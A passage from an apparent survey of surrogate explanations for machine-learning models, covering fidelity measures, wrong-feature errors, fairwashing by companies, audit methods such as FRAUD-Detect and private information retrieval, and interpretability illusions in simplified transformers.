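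The slope becomes informative if we know that the function changes only slowly, or if the developer vouches that the explanation holds throughout a stated region. Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are meaningless without such information. This conclusion is strong for a result about very large classes of functions, because a trained network may well be simpler than the worst case in its class. But anyone who makes this objection has to show that the network is simple, which the explanation does not do.

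### Whether only real inputs matter

Anyone measuring fidelity has to choose which inputs to use. Marton and colleagues choose real inputs and give little weight to regions with few data points, saying they are not interested in data points that do not occur in reality. But those regions can also contain inputs that do occur, though rarely.

Their argument is convincing for inputs that never occur, but less so for rare ones. No client is nine months behind on payments after a year without a bill, so a small tree should not use a split on such a client. Rare inputs, however, are often where people most fear a failure. The network has had few examples to learn from, and its mistakes may be serious. A hospital's network might receive cases of a common infection every day and of a dangerous drug reaction twice a year, yet a surrogate that was wrong about every such reaction would lose almost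 no fidelity.

Rare inputs can also become common, as when a recession causes many more clients to fall behind on their payments. The linear surrogate that Eshbaugh fitted to a network for house prices had a fidelity of about 0.65 in middle-income districts, but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth, which the training data left out. Part of that drop may come from the measure, which divides the surrogate's error by the variation in the network's predictions, since prices may vary less in poor districts. Unfamiliar inputs do not always lower fidelity, which held up in the richest tenth even though the training data left those districts out too. Simplified proxies for language models can also fail on unfamiliar inputs.

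People may also choose their inputs deliberately. Someone who wants a fraudulent application approved will look for inputs the network gets wrong, however unusual they are. Average fidelity over ordinary applicants is a poor guide to that person's chance of success.

None of this is a reason to weight all conceivable inputs equally, which would bring back the impossible clients. One alternative is to give each real input a weight c(x) for how much a mistake about it would matter:

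$$\mathrm{Fid}_c(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\,c(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=g(x)\}\,]}{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\,c(x)\,]}$$

The indicator **1** equals one if the network and the surrogate agree and zero otherwise. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network on 9,990 of 10,000 inputs, and each of the other ten has a thousand times the weight of an input on which they agree. Its ordinary fidelity is 99.9%, but its weighted fidelity is about 50%. The weights are a judgement about consequences, and people with different purposes will choose different ones.

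A small tree may not serve all of these purposes at once. In the two-dimensional experiment, the I-Net's tree described what the network did with its data very well, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what the network does at the top right. That person could fit a second tree to queries from the top right alone.

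## Surrogates that match the predictions by a different rule

Data on real clients exposed the missed-region error in the credit card tree. The same data might not expose a wrong-feature error, such as the tree testing the August bill when the network relies on the September one. Real features tend to be correlated, so the two rules can give almost the same answers.

### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

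Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead. The proof of their Theorem 3.1 is an example with two features:

1. Draw x₁ from a standard normal distribution and set x₂ equal to x₁, so that the two features match on every real input.
2. Let the model f answer 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.
3. Let the surrogate g answer 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.
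4. Since x₁ = x₂ on every real input, both conditions hold or neither does. The two answers are always the same, and Fid_P(g) = 1.

In the proof, x₂ is a feature that users do not want the model to use, such as race, and x₁ is one they do want it to use. Someone who read the surrogate would conclude that the model uses only x₁, when it actually uses only x₂.

The two rules disagree when the features have different signs. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, for example, the model outputs 0 and the surrogate outputs 1. If the two features were drawn independently for the queries, their signs would differ half the time, so fidelity on the queries would be 50%, which a constant surrogate would also achieve.

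Real features seldom match perfectly. If x₁ and x₂ were jointly normal with correlation ρ, the surrogate's fidelity on real inputs would be 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or about 86% for a correlation of 0.9 and 95.5% for 0.99. The surrogate and the network would then disagree on some real inputs, but small trees often disagree with a network that much, so nobody would have a particular reason to suspect that the surrogate uses the wrong feature.

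### Rebuilding a forbidden feature from permitted ones

Theorem 3.2 gives a more general condition. Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that users trust a model if its surrogate includes the features they want, leaves out the forbidden ones, and disagrees with the model on at most a share ε₊ of real inputs. Such a surrogate can exist even for a model that uses forbidden features, if the permitted features contain enough information to reconstruct them. For example, if people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, the surrogate for a model that tests race can test zip code instead.

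The theorem adds up three sources of disagreement:

- e is the disagreement between the model and its best readable surrogate, with no restriction on features.
- ε_R is the disagreement between the model and its best imitation, however complicated, that meets the users' wishes about features. It is small if the permitted features can replace the forbidden ones.
- ε_A is the extra disagreement from making a readable surrogate of that imitation meet the same wishes. (The paper prints the two terms of this difference in the wrong order, but the proof works once they are swapped.)

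The best readable surrogate that meets the users' wishes then disagrees with the model on at most e + 2ε_R + ε_A of real inputs. The proof uses the fact that if two models disagree on an input, any third model must disagree with at least one of them. ε_R appears twice because the proof goes from the model to the imitation and back. With e = 3%, ε_R = 2% and ε_A = 1%, the bound is 8%, so a surrogate with at least 92% fidelity could hide the forbidden feature completely.

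For a study with law students, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a surrogate for a bail model that used race and gender. The surrogate used neither, yet it agreed with the model on 98.2% of test cases. The researchers left these features out deliberately, but this can also happen by accident, because a tree-growing algorithm picks whichever of two similar features gives the slightly better split.

### Inputs that tell the two rules apart

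When two features always occur together, collecting more real data does not show which one a model uses. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) illustrates this with two models that diagnose patients from X-rays. One uses signs of disease and the other uses how the patient was positioned. If sick patients are always positioned one way and healthy patients another, both models give the same diagnosis for every patient, however many hospitals contribute images. The models would differ on a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. No such patient appears in the real data, but a researcher could create the image by adding signs of disease to a healthy patient's X-ray.

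The same method works for a network and its surrogate. Start with x₁ = x₂ = 1 in the example from Theorem 3.1, where both answer 1, and change one feature at a time:

| x₁ | x₂ | Model f | Surrogate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Changing x₁ affects only the surrogate's output, and changing x₂ affects only the model's. Checking this takes three queries and no training data. An auditor could test the August and September bills of an invented credit card client in the same way.

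A missed-region error is the reverse:

| | Missed-region error | Wrong-feature error |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on real inputs | Low | High |
| Where the two models disagree | Real inputs that the queries hardly covered | Inputs that rarely or never occur |
| What exposes the error | Real inputs, or knowledge of where they lie | Made-up inputs in which matching features differ |

The choice of inputs for fitting the surrogate involves a trade-off, because invented queries like those that produced the bad credit card tree also give some protection against wrong-feature errors. On real inputs from the example, a split on x₁ and a split on x₂ both remove all uncertainty about the answer, so the algorithm may choose the wrong one. On queries that vary the features independently, a split on x₂ still removes all the uncertainty, but a split on x₁ removes none.

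A difference between the surrogate and the network on inputs that never occur matters to a court that wants to know whether the network uses race, and to a client who pays off the August bill in the hope of a better answer, though it is harmless to someone who only wants to predict the network's answers on cases like past ones. Training puts little constraint on a network's answers to strange inputs, so an auditor should prefer small, plausible changes. If a feature matters only when its value is absurd, we learn little about how the network treats real clients.

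### Whether a surrogate must be wrong

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that surrogate explanations "must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the model completely, people could use it instead of the model, so a surrogate for a model still in use must differ from it somewhere. If the surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and people may not know which of its explanations to trust. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start.

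The argument is convincing for small trees. It does not rule out an exact surrogate that is too large to read, like some that Vidal and Ferry describe for tree ensembles, but that would not help a reader either. However, the argument covers only disagreement between the surrogate and the model, and a wrong-feature error can occur even when they agree on every real input. The surrogate in Theorem 3.1 could replace the model for every real case without anyone noticing, and it would still be wrong about the feature.

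Rudin makes this point separately, considers it more important, and illustrates it with COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to them even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the race term in the linear model may have compensated for nonlinear relationships that the model could not fit. ProPublica's model therefore could not establish whether COMPAS uses race. It may have falsely suggested that COMPAS does, which would be the opposite of the error in the bail study, where a surrogate hid the use of race. Rudin proposes calling such models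 "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that many useful scientific models are partly false. The ideal gas law ignores the interactions between gas molecules. Under many conditions these have little effect on the pressure, and leaving them out makes the important relationships easier to see. Fleisher argues that LIME does something similar when it sets the influence of minor features to zero. On this view, a surrogate can give real understanding even though it calculates differently from the network and sometimes makes different predictions.

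Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, for instance at high pressure. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that simplified explanations keep their value as long as users remain aware of where the explanations depart from the model. An auditor with only the credit card tree and its 82.7% score would not know where the tree departs from the model.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, takes a stricter view, based on a theory of idealization that permits distorting only what makes no difference to the result. A model from the Dutch health institute broke this rule by assuming that nitrogen pollution from roads spread only five kilometres while pollution from farms travelled much further. The assumption simplified the calculation but put too much of the blame on farms. Sullivan considers two ways to test a surrogate:

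- Under the map rule, the surrogate must give the same output as the network for every input.
- Under the elimination rule, the network's decision must stay the same after someone removes the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant.

On real inputs, the surrogate in Theorem 3.1 passes the map rule perfectly. It fails the elimination rule because it treats x₂ as irrelevant, although the model uses only x₂. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the elimination rule, but Han and colleagues came close by changing the features that each method ranked as least important.

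Fleisher's reply therefore refutes the claim that any disagreement makes a surrogate worthless, but it does not justify believing untested inferences about features drawn from a surrogate. Physicists can rely on the gas law because they checked that the interactions it leaves out hardly matter under the conditions where they use it.

### Whether a network has only one explanation

There is a definite answer to whether a network's output changes with a given input feature, and queries can help find it. It is less clear that there is a single correct account of the steps between input and output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could search through the possible explanations.

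Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and then that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1. Both methods give the same answer for all four possible input pairs, but their intermediate steps differ.

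Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways:

- They listed every circuit, meaning a subset of the network's units and connections, and ran each one alone. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
- They took two known ways of computing XOR and looked for units that carried out the intermediate steps. To check a match, they replaced the units' values with those from another input and compared the effect with what the algorithm implied. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

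As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

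These counts overstate the disagreement because they count the same algorithm twice when it appears in two places. But both XOR algorithms passed the test perfectly in the same network, so the test does not single out one of them. Choosing the simplest explanation does not always help either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other, so a rule that treats mirror images equally cannot choose between them.

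Evidence from larger networks is mixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models while varying how common the input words were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the circuits were versions of one computation, which would make the differences between them less worrying. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that its circuits could not replace one another.

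Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of twelve units in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, and overwriting all twelve units often made a model prefer the answer to the first step. Among the questions where this worked, two subsets with no units in common could each have this effect alone in 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. Someone who found one of these subsets might well have mistaken it for the only cause.

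Méloux and colleagues note that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation of it. Uniqueness also matters less for surrogates than one might expect. Both inputs affect the answer in every explanation of the XOR network, so a surrogate can be wrong about which features affect the answer even if many accounts of the network's internal steps are correct.

### What the network does and what is true in the world

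A surrogate with the right outputs and the right features still describes only the network. In Eshbaugh's insurance experiment, the linear surrogate matched the network closely but predicted actual costs worse than a linear model fitted directly to them. The directly fitted model would have been a better way to learn what makes insurance expensive.

The housing experiment, in which Eshbaugh left the poorest and richest tenths of districts out of the training data, shows that fidelity can also stay the same while the network gets worse. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in predicting house prices:

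| Districts | Surrogate's fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Poorest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Richest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The network's error was 79% higher in the richest districts than in the middle ones, but the surrogate matched its predictions equally well in both. The surrogate's error was 38% higher than the network's in the middle districts and 9% lower in the richest. In the poorest districts, the surrogate matched the network's predictions far less well than elsewhere, yet its accuracy was closer to the network's than in the middle districts.

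It helps to separate three claims that people may take from a surrogate, because each needs different evidence:

- **What the network outputs.** Fidelity supports this claim, if someone measures it on the relevant inputs.
- **Which features drive the output.** This requires changing features separately and checking the network's answers.
- **What is true in the world.** This requires data on actual outcomes, and claims about causes also require experiments or other knowledge of the subject.

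A 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, which Oh and Jin discuss, illustrates all three. Its networks detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays and did well on test images from the same sources as the training data. Explanations of their outputs highlighted, among other things, the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image, and this changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the markers did influence the networks. The markers are not a sign of infection, but they helped because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

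Here the explanation was right about the network, and it would have misled only someone who took it as an explanation of the disease. Oh and Jin argue that neither better predictions nor more faithful explanations can make it a reliable account of the disease, since even a model that predicts perfectly may work quite differently from the thing it predicts. They accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the disease, but doctors would then have to test it on patients.

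## Surrogates built to hide a rule

A surrogate can use the wrong feature by accident, but a company with something to hide can also make this happen deliberately. It can choose the sample used to fit the surrogate, pick the most flattering of many surrogates, or give false answers to whoever fits one. The surrogate can still have high fidelity in each case, and detecting the manipulation usually takes data that the company does not control.

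### Elves and ogres

Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, imagine a bank that lends only to elves who earn more than 10 coins a month. Ogres get no loans, whatever they earn. A regulator requires the bank to publish a decision tree fitted to its decisions with CART, and limits the depth to keep the tree readable. The bank may choose the sample. Suppose it picks these ten creatures:

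| | High salary | Low salary |
|---|---|---|
| Elves | 3 (approved) | 3 (refused) |
| Ogres | 2 (refused) | 2 (refused) |

Two trees reproduce the bank's rule exactly. One tests salary first, then species among the high earners, while the other tests species first, then salary among the elves. They classify every creature identically, but most readers would probably find the tree with species at the top more discriminatory.

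For its first split, CART chooses the feature that most reduces Gini impurity, which starts at 0.42 for three approvals and seven refusals. Splitting on salary gives five low earners, all refused (impurity 0), and five high earners, three of them approved (impurity 0.48), for a weighted average of 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24. Splitting on species gives four ogres, all refused (impurity 0), and six elves, three of them approved (impurity 0.5), for a weighted average of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Salary gives the lower average, so CART puts it at the top of the tree.

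The bank's rule gives neither condition priority, so the sample alone determines their order. If the bank replaced one high-earning and one low-earning elf with ogres on the same salaries, the figures would be 0.24 for salary and 0.20 for species, and species would go on top.

Wilhelm and Zweig's Theorem 1 generalizes this. It assumes that the bank approves only applicants with a favourable value on every attribute, and that the attributes are statistically independent in the sample. The tree then tests the attributes in order of how rare the favourable value is, starting with the rarest. For two attributes, with p_e the share of elves and p_s the share of high earners, the difference in impurity is

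$$G(\text{species}) - G(\text{salary}) = 2\,p_e\,p_s\,(p_e - p_s)$$

The bank can push species down the tree just by filling the sample with elves. Suppose 80% of the sample are elves, and 50%, 60% and 70% of it meet the three other requirements respectively. Species then comes fourth, and a depth limit of three removes it. The remaining tree approves anyone who meets the other three requirements. It disagrees with the bank only about ogres who meet all three, who make up 4.2% of the sample, so its fidelity on the sample is 95.8%. Yet it approves 21% of ogres, all of whom the bank rejects.

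In Theorem 2, the regulator supplies the sample and the bank adjusts its rule instead. Let x be the share of ogres and k the number of attributes. Suppose again that the attributes are independent, and that elves are more common than any other favourable value. The bank can then approve up to (1 − x)^k of the sample while keeping species at the last level. With three attributes, this limit is 51.2% if a fifth of the sample are ogres, but 12.5% if half are. To hide its rule on a balanced sample, the bank would therefore have to refuse at least three quarters of the elves as well as the ogres.

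Theorem 3 covers a bank that discriminates less blatantly. It approves all high earners, refuses all low earners, and approves medium earners only if they are elves. If the two species are equally common and salary is independent of species, up to half of all creatures can be medium earners without species becoming the tree's first split. For example, with a quarter on low salaries, half on medium and a quarter on high, the bank approves 75% of elves and 25% of ogres, and the tree still splits on salary first.

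Comparing the approval rates of elves and ogres would expose all of these banks. Wilhelm and Zweig recommend this check for cases where no ogre gets a loan, and warn that smaller disparities are harder to spot. The auditor needs to know each applicant's species and needs a sample that the bank did not pick. A hand-picked sample can be hard to recognize because it can look fair while staying close to the true distribution. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines statistical tests for detecting such samples. These tests require independent data about the population.

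### Searching for a fairer-looking surrogate

A company can also keep the sample and search for a better-looking surrogate. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this practice its name, which they define as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. In their scenario, a group of people complain about a model's decisions and the company has to explain them. The company uses an algorithm called LaundryML to find a rule list, a series of if-then rules applied in order, that minimizes

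$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

Disagreement is the share of these people who get different answers from the list and the model. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable answers, K is the number of rules, and β and λ are weights. After finding the best list, LaundryML forbids one of that list's conditions and searches again, repeating this until it has 50 lists to choose from.

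Aïvodji and colleagues tried twelve combinations of weights on each of two datasets. They kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model and selected the one with the highest fidelity:

| What the model predicts | Model's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.13 (by sex) | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 0.17 (by race) | 0.080 | 74.8% |

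Gender was the second most influential feature in the income model but the least influential in its surrogate. Race fell from fifth in the reoffending model to thirteenth in its surrogate.

A constant surrogate, which gives everyone the same prediction, has an unfairness of zero, so low unfairness is easy to achieve. The harder task for the company is keeping fidelity high. About a quarter of the people in the income data earn more than $50,000, so a constant surrogate would probably match the model around 80% of the time. The fairwashed list does clearly better. The list for reoffending matches its model 74.8% of the time, which makes it easier to challenge.

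LaundryML can also explain individual refusals. With a high weight on fairness, it found a rule list for each of 2,634 women with unfavourable predictions. Each list gave the same answer as the model and had no unfairness among similar people. A rule list that refused everyone would also pass this test, so the result is less bad than it sounds, but it does show that an explanation of a single decision has to meet very few requirements.

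Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the experiment with four datasets, four kinds of model and four measures of unfairness. Logistic regressions with less than half the model's unfairness still had a fidelity above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit card default. The marketing and credit card figures are weaker evidence. Only about one customer in nine accepted the marketing offer, so a surrogate that always predicted a refusal would also have high fidelity. The credit card models already had an unfairness of at most 0.04.

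Aïvodji and colleagues tested fairwashed surrogates on people the company had not seen when building the surrogates, and found nearly the same combinations of fidelity and unfairness as before. Only a fraction of the surrogates lost enough fidelity to raise suspicion, so an auditor cannot rely on this test to expose them.

Many of the surrogates also matched other models closely. In the income data, one that matched a neural network on 95% of people matched three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. There was little unfairness to hide in this example, because the surrogate's own unfairness could be up to 0.05 and the network's was only 0.06 on the measure used. The models had also learned from the same data, so they presumably agreed about most people. Still, a company that updates its model may be able to keep using the old explanation.

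The paper concludes that fidelity alone cannot reveal fairwashing. It instead calculates how unfair the fairest and least fair surrogates are at a given fidelity. For this calculation, the auditor needs the features and group membership of the people concerned and the model's decisions about them. A wide gap between the two surrogates means that the company had plenty of room to choose how fair its surrogate looked, but does not show whether it engaged in fairwashing.

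### Comparing the errors for two groups

In 2022, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, proposed a test called FRAUD-Detect. It relies on the fact that a surrogate can close a gap between two groups only by making different errors about them. Suppose a network approves 70 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and compare two invented surrogates:

| | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
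|---|---|---|
| Approves, of the 70 men the network approved | 63 | 58 |
| Approves, of the 30 men the network refused | 3 | 2 |
| Approves, of the 50 women the network approved | 45 | 48 |
| Approves, of the 50 women the network refused | 5 | 12 |
| Approval rates, men and women | 66% and 50% | 60% and 60% |
| Fidelity, men and women | 90% and 90% | 86% and 86% |

The fairwashed surrogate has the same fidelity for men and women, but it mostly errs against men and in favour of women. FRAUD-Detect calculates four rates for each group: how often the surrogate approves and refuses people the network approved, and how often it approves and refuses people the network refused. With C₀ and C₁ as the lists of rates for the two groups, the test statistic is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

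$$\mathrm{KL}(C_0, C_1) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} C_{0,i}\,\ln\frac{C_{0,i}}{C_{1,i}}$$

The divergence is zero for the honest surrogate and about 0.23 for the fairwashed one. The auditor suspects fairwashing if it exceeds a chosen threshold.

The honest surrogate also understates the network's unfairness, showing a gap of 16 points instead of 20. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when an imperfect surrogate has the same error rates for both groups, so an understated gap does not prove dishonesty. The surrogate's gap equals the network's gap multiplied by T − F, where T is the share of the network's approvals that the surrogate also approves and F is the share of the network's refusals that the surrogate approves. Here T − F is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which reduces the 20-point gap to 16.

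In the experiments, the divergence rose as the surrogates became more fairwashed. For trees imitating one model that predicted reoffending, halving the unfairness quadrupled the divergence, and in some cases fairwashed surrogates differed by more than 0.6 from those that were not fairwashed.

A company that knows about the test can look for a surrogate that falls just below the threshold. Shamsabadi and colleagues tried this with a model of reoffending that had a gap of 21.4 points. At a threshold of 0.2, they found a surrogate that passed with no gap. At 0.1, the smallest gap they could achieve was 10.7 points. They consider the detector robust, but a company could still hide half the gap at the stricter threshold. Lowering the threshold further would risk false accusations, because the bar exam results of Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that honestly built surrogates also make different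 errors about different groups.

To use FRAUD-Detect, an auditor must be able to query the surrogate and must know the features and group membership of the people who complained, as well as the decisions they received. The auditor doesn't need the network or its training data.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) presents AXE, a test for explanations that list a model's most important features. AXE uses only real inputs, because some models behave differently on artificial queries, which can mislead methods that rely on them. It predicts the model's answer for one person from the model's answers for the most similar people, measuring similarity only by the features that the explanation names. If the prediction is poor, the explanation probably names the wrong features. AXE detected every manipulated explanation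 in the paper's tests.

The auditor needs a real dataset with the model's answers, though not necessarily the training data. AXE measures how well features predict the answers, not whether the model uses them. If a permitted feature predicts the answers as well as race does, as in the proof by Lakkaraju and Bastani, the auditor cannot tell from AXE which one the model relies on.

### When the company supplies the answers

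FRAUD-Detect depends on people reporting the decisions they received. Many audits instead use an interface that the company sets up for the auditor. If the company puts a different model behind that interface from the one it uses on customers, the auditor can fit a surrogate honestly and measure excellent fidelity, yet the surrogate will describe the wrong model.

An auditor with no other source of information cannot detect this, as Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues show in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. Their argument is short:

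1. The company knows the auditor's queries and measure of fairness. If its real answers would fail, it looks for a set of answers that would pass.
2. If there is no such set, every company would fail on these queries, so the audit could not recognize a fair one.
3. If there is one, the company returns it, and the auditor sees the same answers that a fair company might have given.

More queries do not help, because the company can answer those in the same way.

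The remedy is a second source that the company does not control, such as decisions collected through the website that ordinary customers use. The two sources need not have the same fields. For example, a hiring company's audit interface might have a field for gender, while the public application form has only a name. The auditor can then guess gender from the name, compare the two sources, and count the inconsistencies. Wrong guesses will produce some inconsistencies even if the company is honest. If 94.2% of the guesses are right, the auditor should expect about seven inconsistencies in 127 comparisons, and a much higher number would suggest manipulation.

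Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this with a model that gave women favourable answers at only 24% of the rate for men. Reversing about 32% of its unfavourable answers to women was enough to pass a rule requiring at least 80%. An auditor who used 127 of 750 queries for comparisons detected the manipulation 70% of the time, and about 340 comparisons raised this to 100%. By the paper's formula, 127 comparisons should reveal about 43 inconsistencies, which would make detection almost certain. The simulated detection rate may be lower because the company changed answers only for women.

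The auditor needs real decisions from the second source and an independent estimate of the matching's accuracy. If the company supplied the estimate, it could exaggerate the error rate and blame all the inconsistencies on mismatches. The company must also be unable to recognize the auditor among its customers. Meta recognized the queries of Japanese regulators investigating fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements it found, according to a 2025 Reuters report cited in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026).

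A second source also doesn't help if the auditor is colluding with the company. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers audits in which several parties pool their results and one of them colludes. Cryptographic proofs can show that each party calculated correctly, but not that it used the model's real answers.

### Using what the auditor already knows

The impossibility argument assumes that the auditor has no idea what the answers should be, but auditors often have some idea. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has cases with known correct answers. A company that changes its answers to look fair will usually get more of these cases wrong, so an unusually high error rate is a warning sign.

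The auditor has to keep these cases secret. If the company knows which answers the auditor would find plausible, it can choose a set of answers that is both plausible and fair. The method also fails if the correct answers show no gap between the groups, because the company may then be able to make its answers look fair without making them less accurate.

The main difficulty is that honest models make mistakes too. In tests on employment records and photographs of celebrities, their error rates ranged from about 10% to 20%, which left room for extra errors and let the company hide a gap of 10 to 20 points. With up to 5,000 labelled cases, the gap it could hide approached zero in only one of four settings, recognizing whether someone was smiling. Models do this well, so the auditor could set a strict limit on errors. The auditor needs a private set of real cases with correct answers and group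 membership, which is expensive to collect and may still not be enough.

A company can pass an audit by falsifying very few answers. With 400 queries, 200 for each group, changing one answer shifts a group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two changes hide a gap of one point. If the auditor already knows the company's real answers to 20 of the queries, and the company cannot tell which ones, the auditor has only about a 10% chance of catching at least one of the two changes.

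Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer a much longer list of queries. The auditor then uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method, to obtain the answers to the 400 queries that count without revealing which they are. The company therefore has to make the whole list look fair, with a margin for chance. The researchers prove that this requires many more changes. The auditor needs the long list of inputs, each input's group membership, and a few answers obtained elsewhere, such as through the company's public service.

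### Choosing among true explanations

A company can mislead people without saying anything false about its model. Many companies explain a decision with a counterfactual, a change to the applicant's details that would have reversed it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses Alice a loan and tells her she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been male. The lender had said it preferred explanations with fewer changes, so it should have given her the one about her sex.

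Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the rule that was supposed to select it. They tested how easily an auditor could notice cherry-picking, using an income model and a lender that avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code, the model and the seeds that determine the program's random choices. When the lender claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, the auditor could see that some of its explanations were not the closest. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but found problems in eight of the first hundred.

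An auditor who has the explanations but not the seeds can rarely prove that the explanations were selected, because ordinary random variation can hide the selection. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each with one run that avoided the sensitive features and one that could use any feature. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided them gave explanations with fewer changes on average, so it looked better by that standard.

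They therefore recommend fixing the method, the seeds and the ranking rule in advance instead of trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. The same precaution makes sense for surrogate trees. An auditor who can regenerate a company's tree from the declared sample and seed can confirm that the procedure produces it, but can't tell how many other trees the company made and threw away.

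## Surrogates for language models

A language model is a neural network that takes text as a series of short units, called tokens, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Outsiders rarely see its training data. Meta, for example, does not disclose the training data of its Llama models, although anyone can download their weights. Language models are also far too complicated for a small decision tree to imitate, so researchers use other surrogates:

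- a simplified copy, which is the model itself with some part replaced by something simpler
- a more readable network trained to reproduce the activity inside the model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder
- an open model, whose weights are public, standing in for a closed one

Surrogates for language models look very different from the credit card tree, but their fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it, and they can also match the original model's outputs while using a different rule.

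### Simplified copies

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, an attention step passes information between positions in the text, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. The attention step compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (the key). The better they match, the more information passes from the earlier position to the current one.

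In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([]){}. There were twenty types of bracket, nested at most ten deep, and the researchers tested whether the model could predict the type of closing bracket. It was almost always right, even for arrangements of brackets that never occurred in training, but when the nesting was deeper than in training, it was right about 75% of the time.

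The researchers then simplified the attention step in the second layer. They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and kept only the directions in which these varied most. Even with only four dimensions left, the simplified copy matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. It often differed on new arrangements, where the original was still almost always right, so anyone who studied only the copy would have underestimated how well the original handles them.

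The likely reason is that the copy kept only coarse information. To close the right bracket, the original looks for the most recent bracket at the current depth. The simplified keys and queries still showed whether a depth was odd or even, which may be enough for simple sequences but not for complicated ones. A copy with eight dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12, which the original handled.

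Another simplification, by contrast, would have led someone studying the copy to overestimate the original. This copy gave all its attention to the best match instead of spreading it over several positions. It agreed with the original on both familiar and new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, where the original sometimes failed because it also gave some attention to the wrong brackets.

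Friedman and colleagues suggest that including deeper sequences in the data could narrow the gap for the four-dimensional copy, though a simplification may still discard a very important feature that varies little. The researchers used no data to build the copy that produced the overestimate, so data cannot explain that error.

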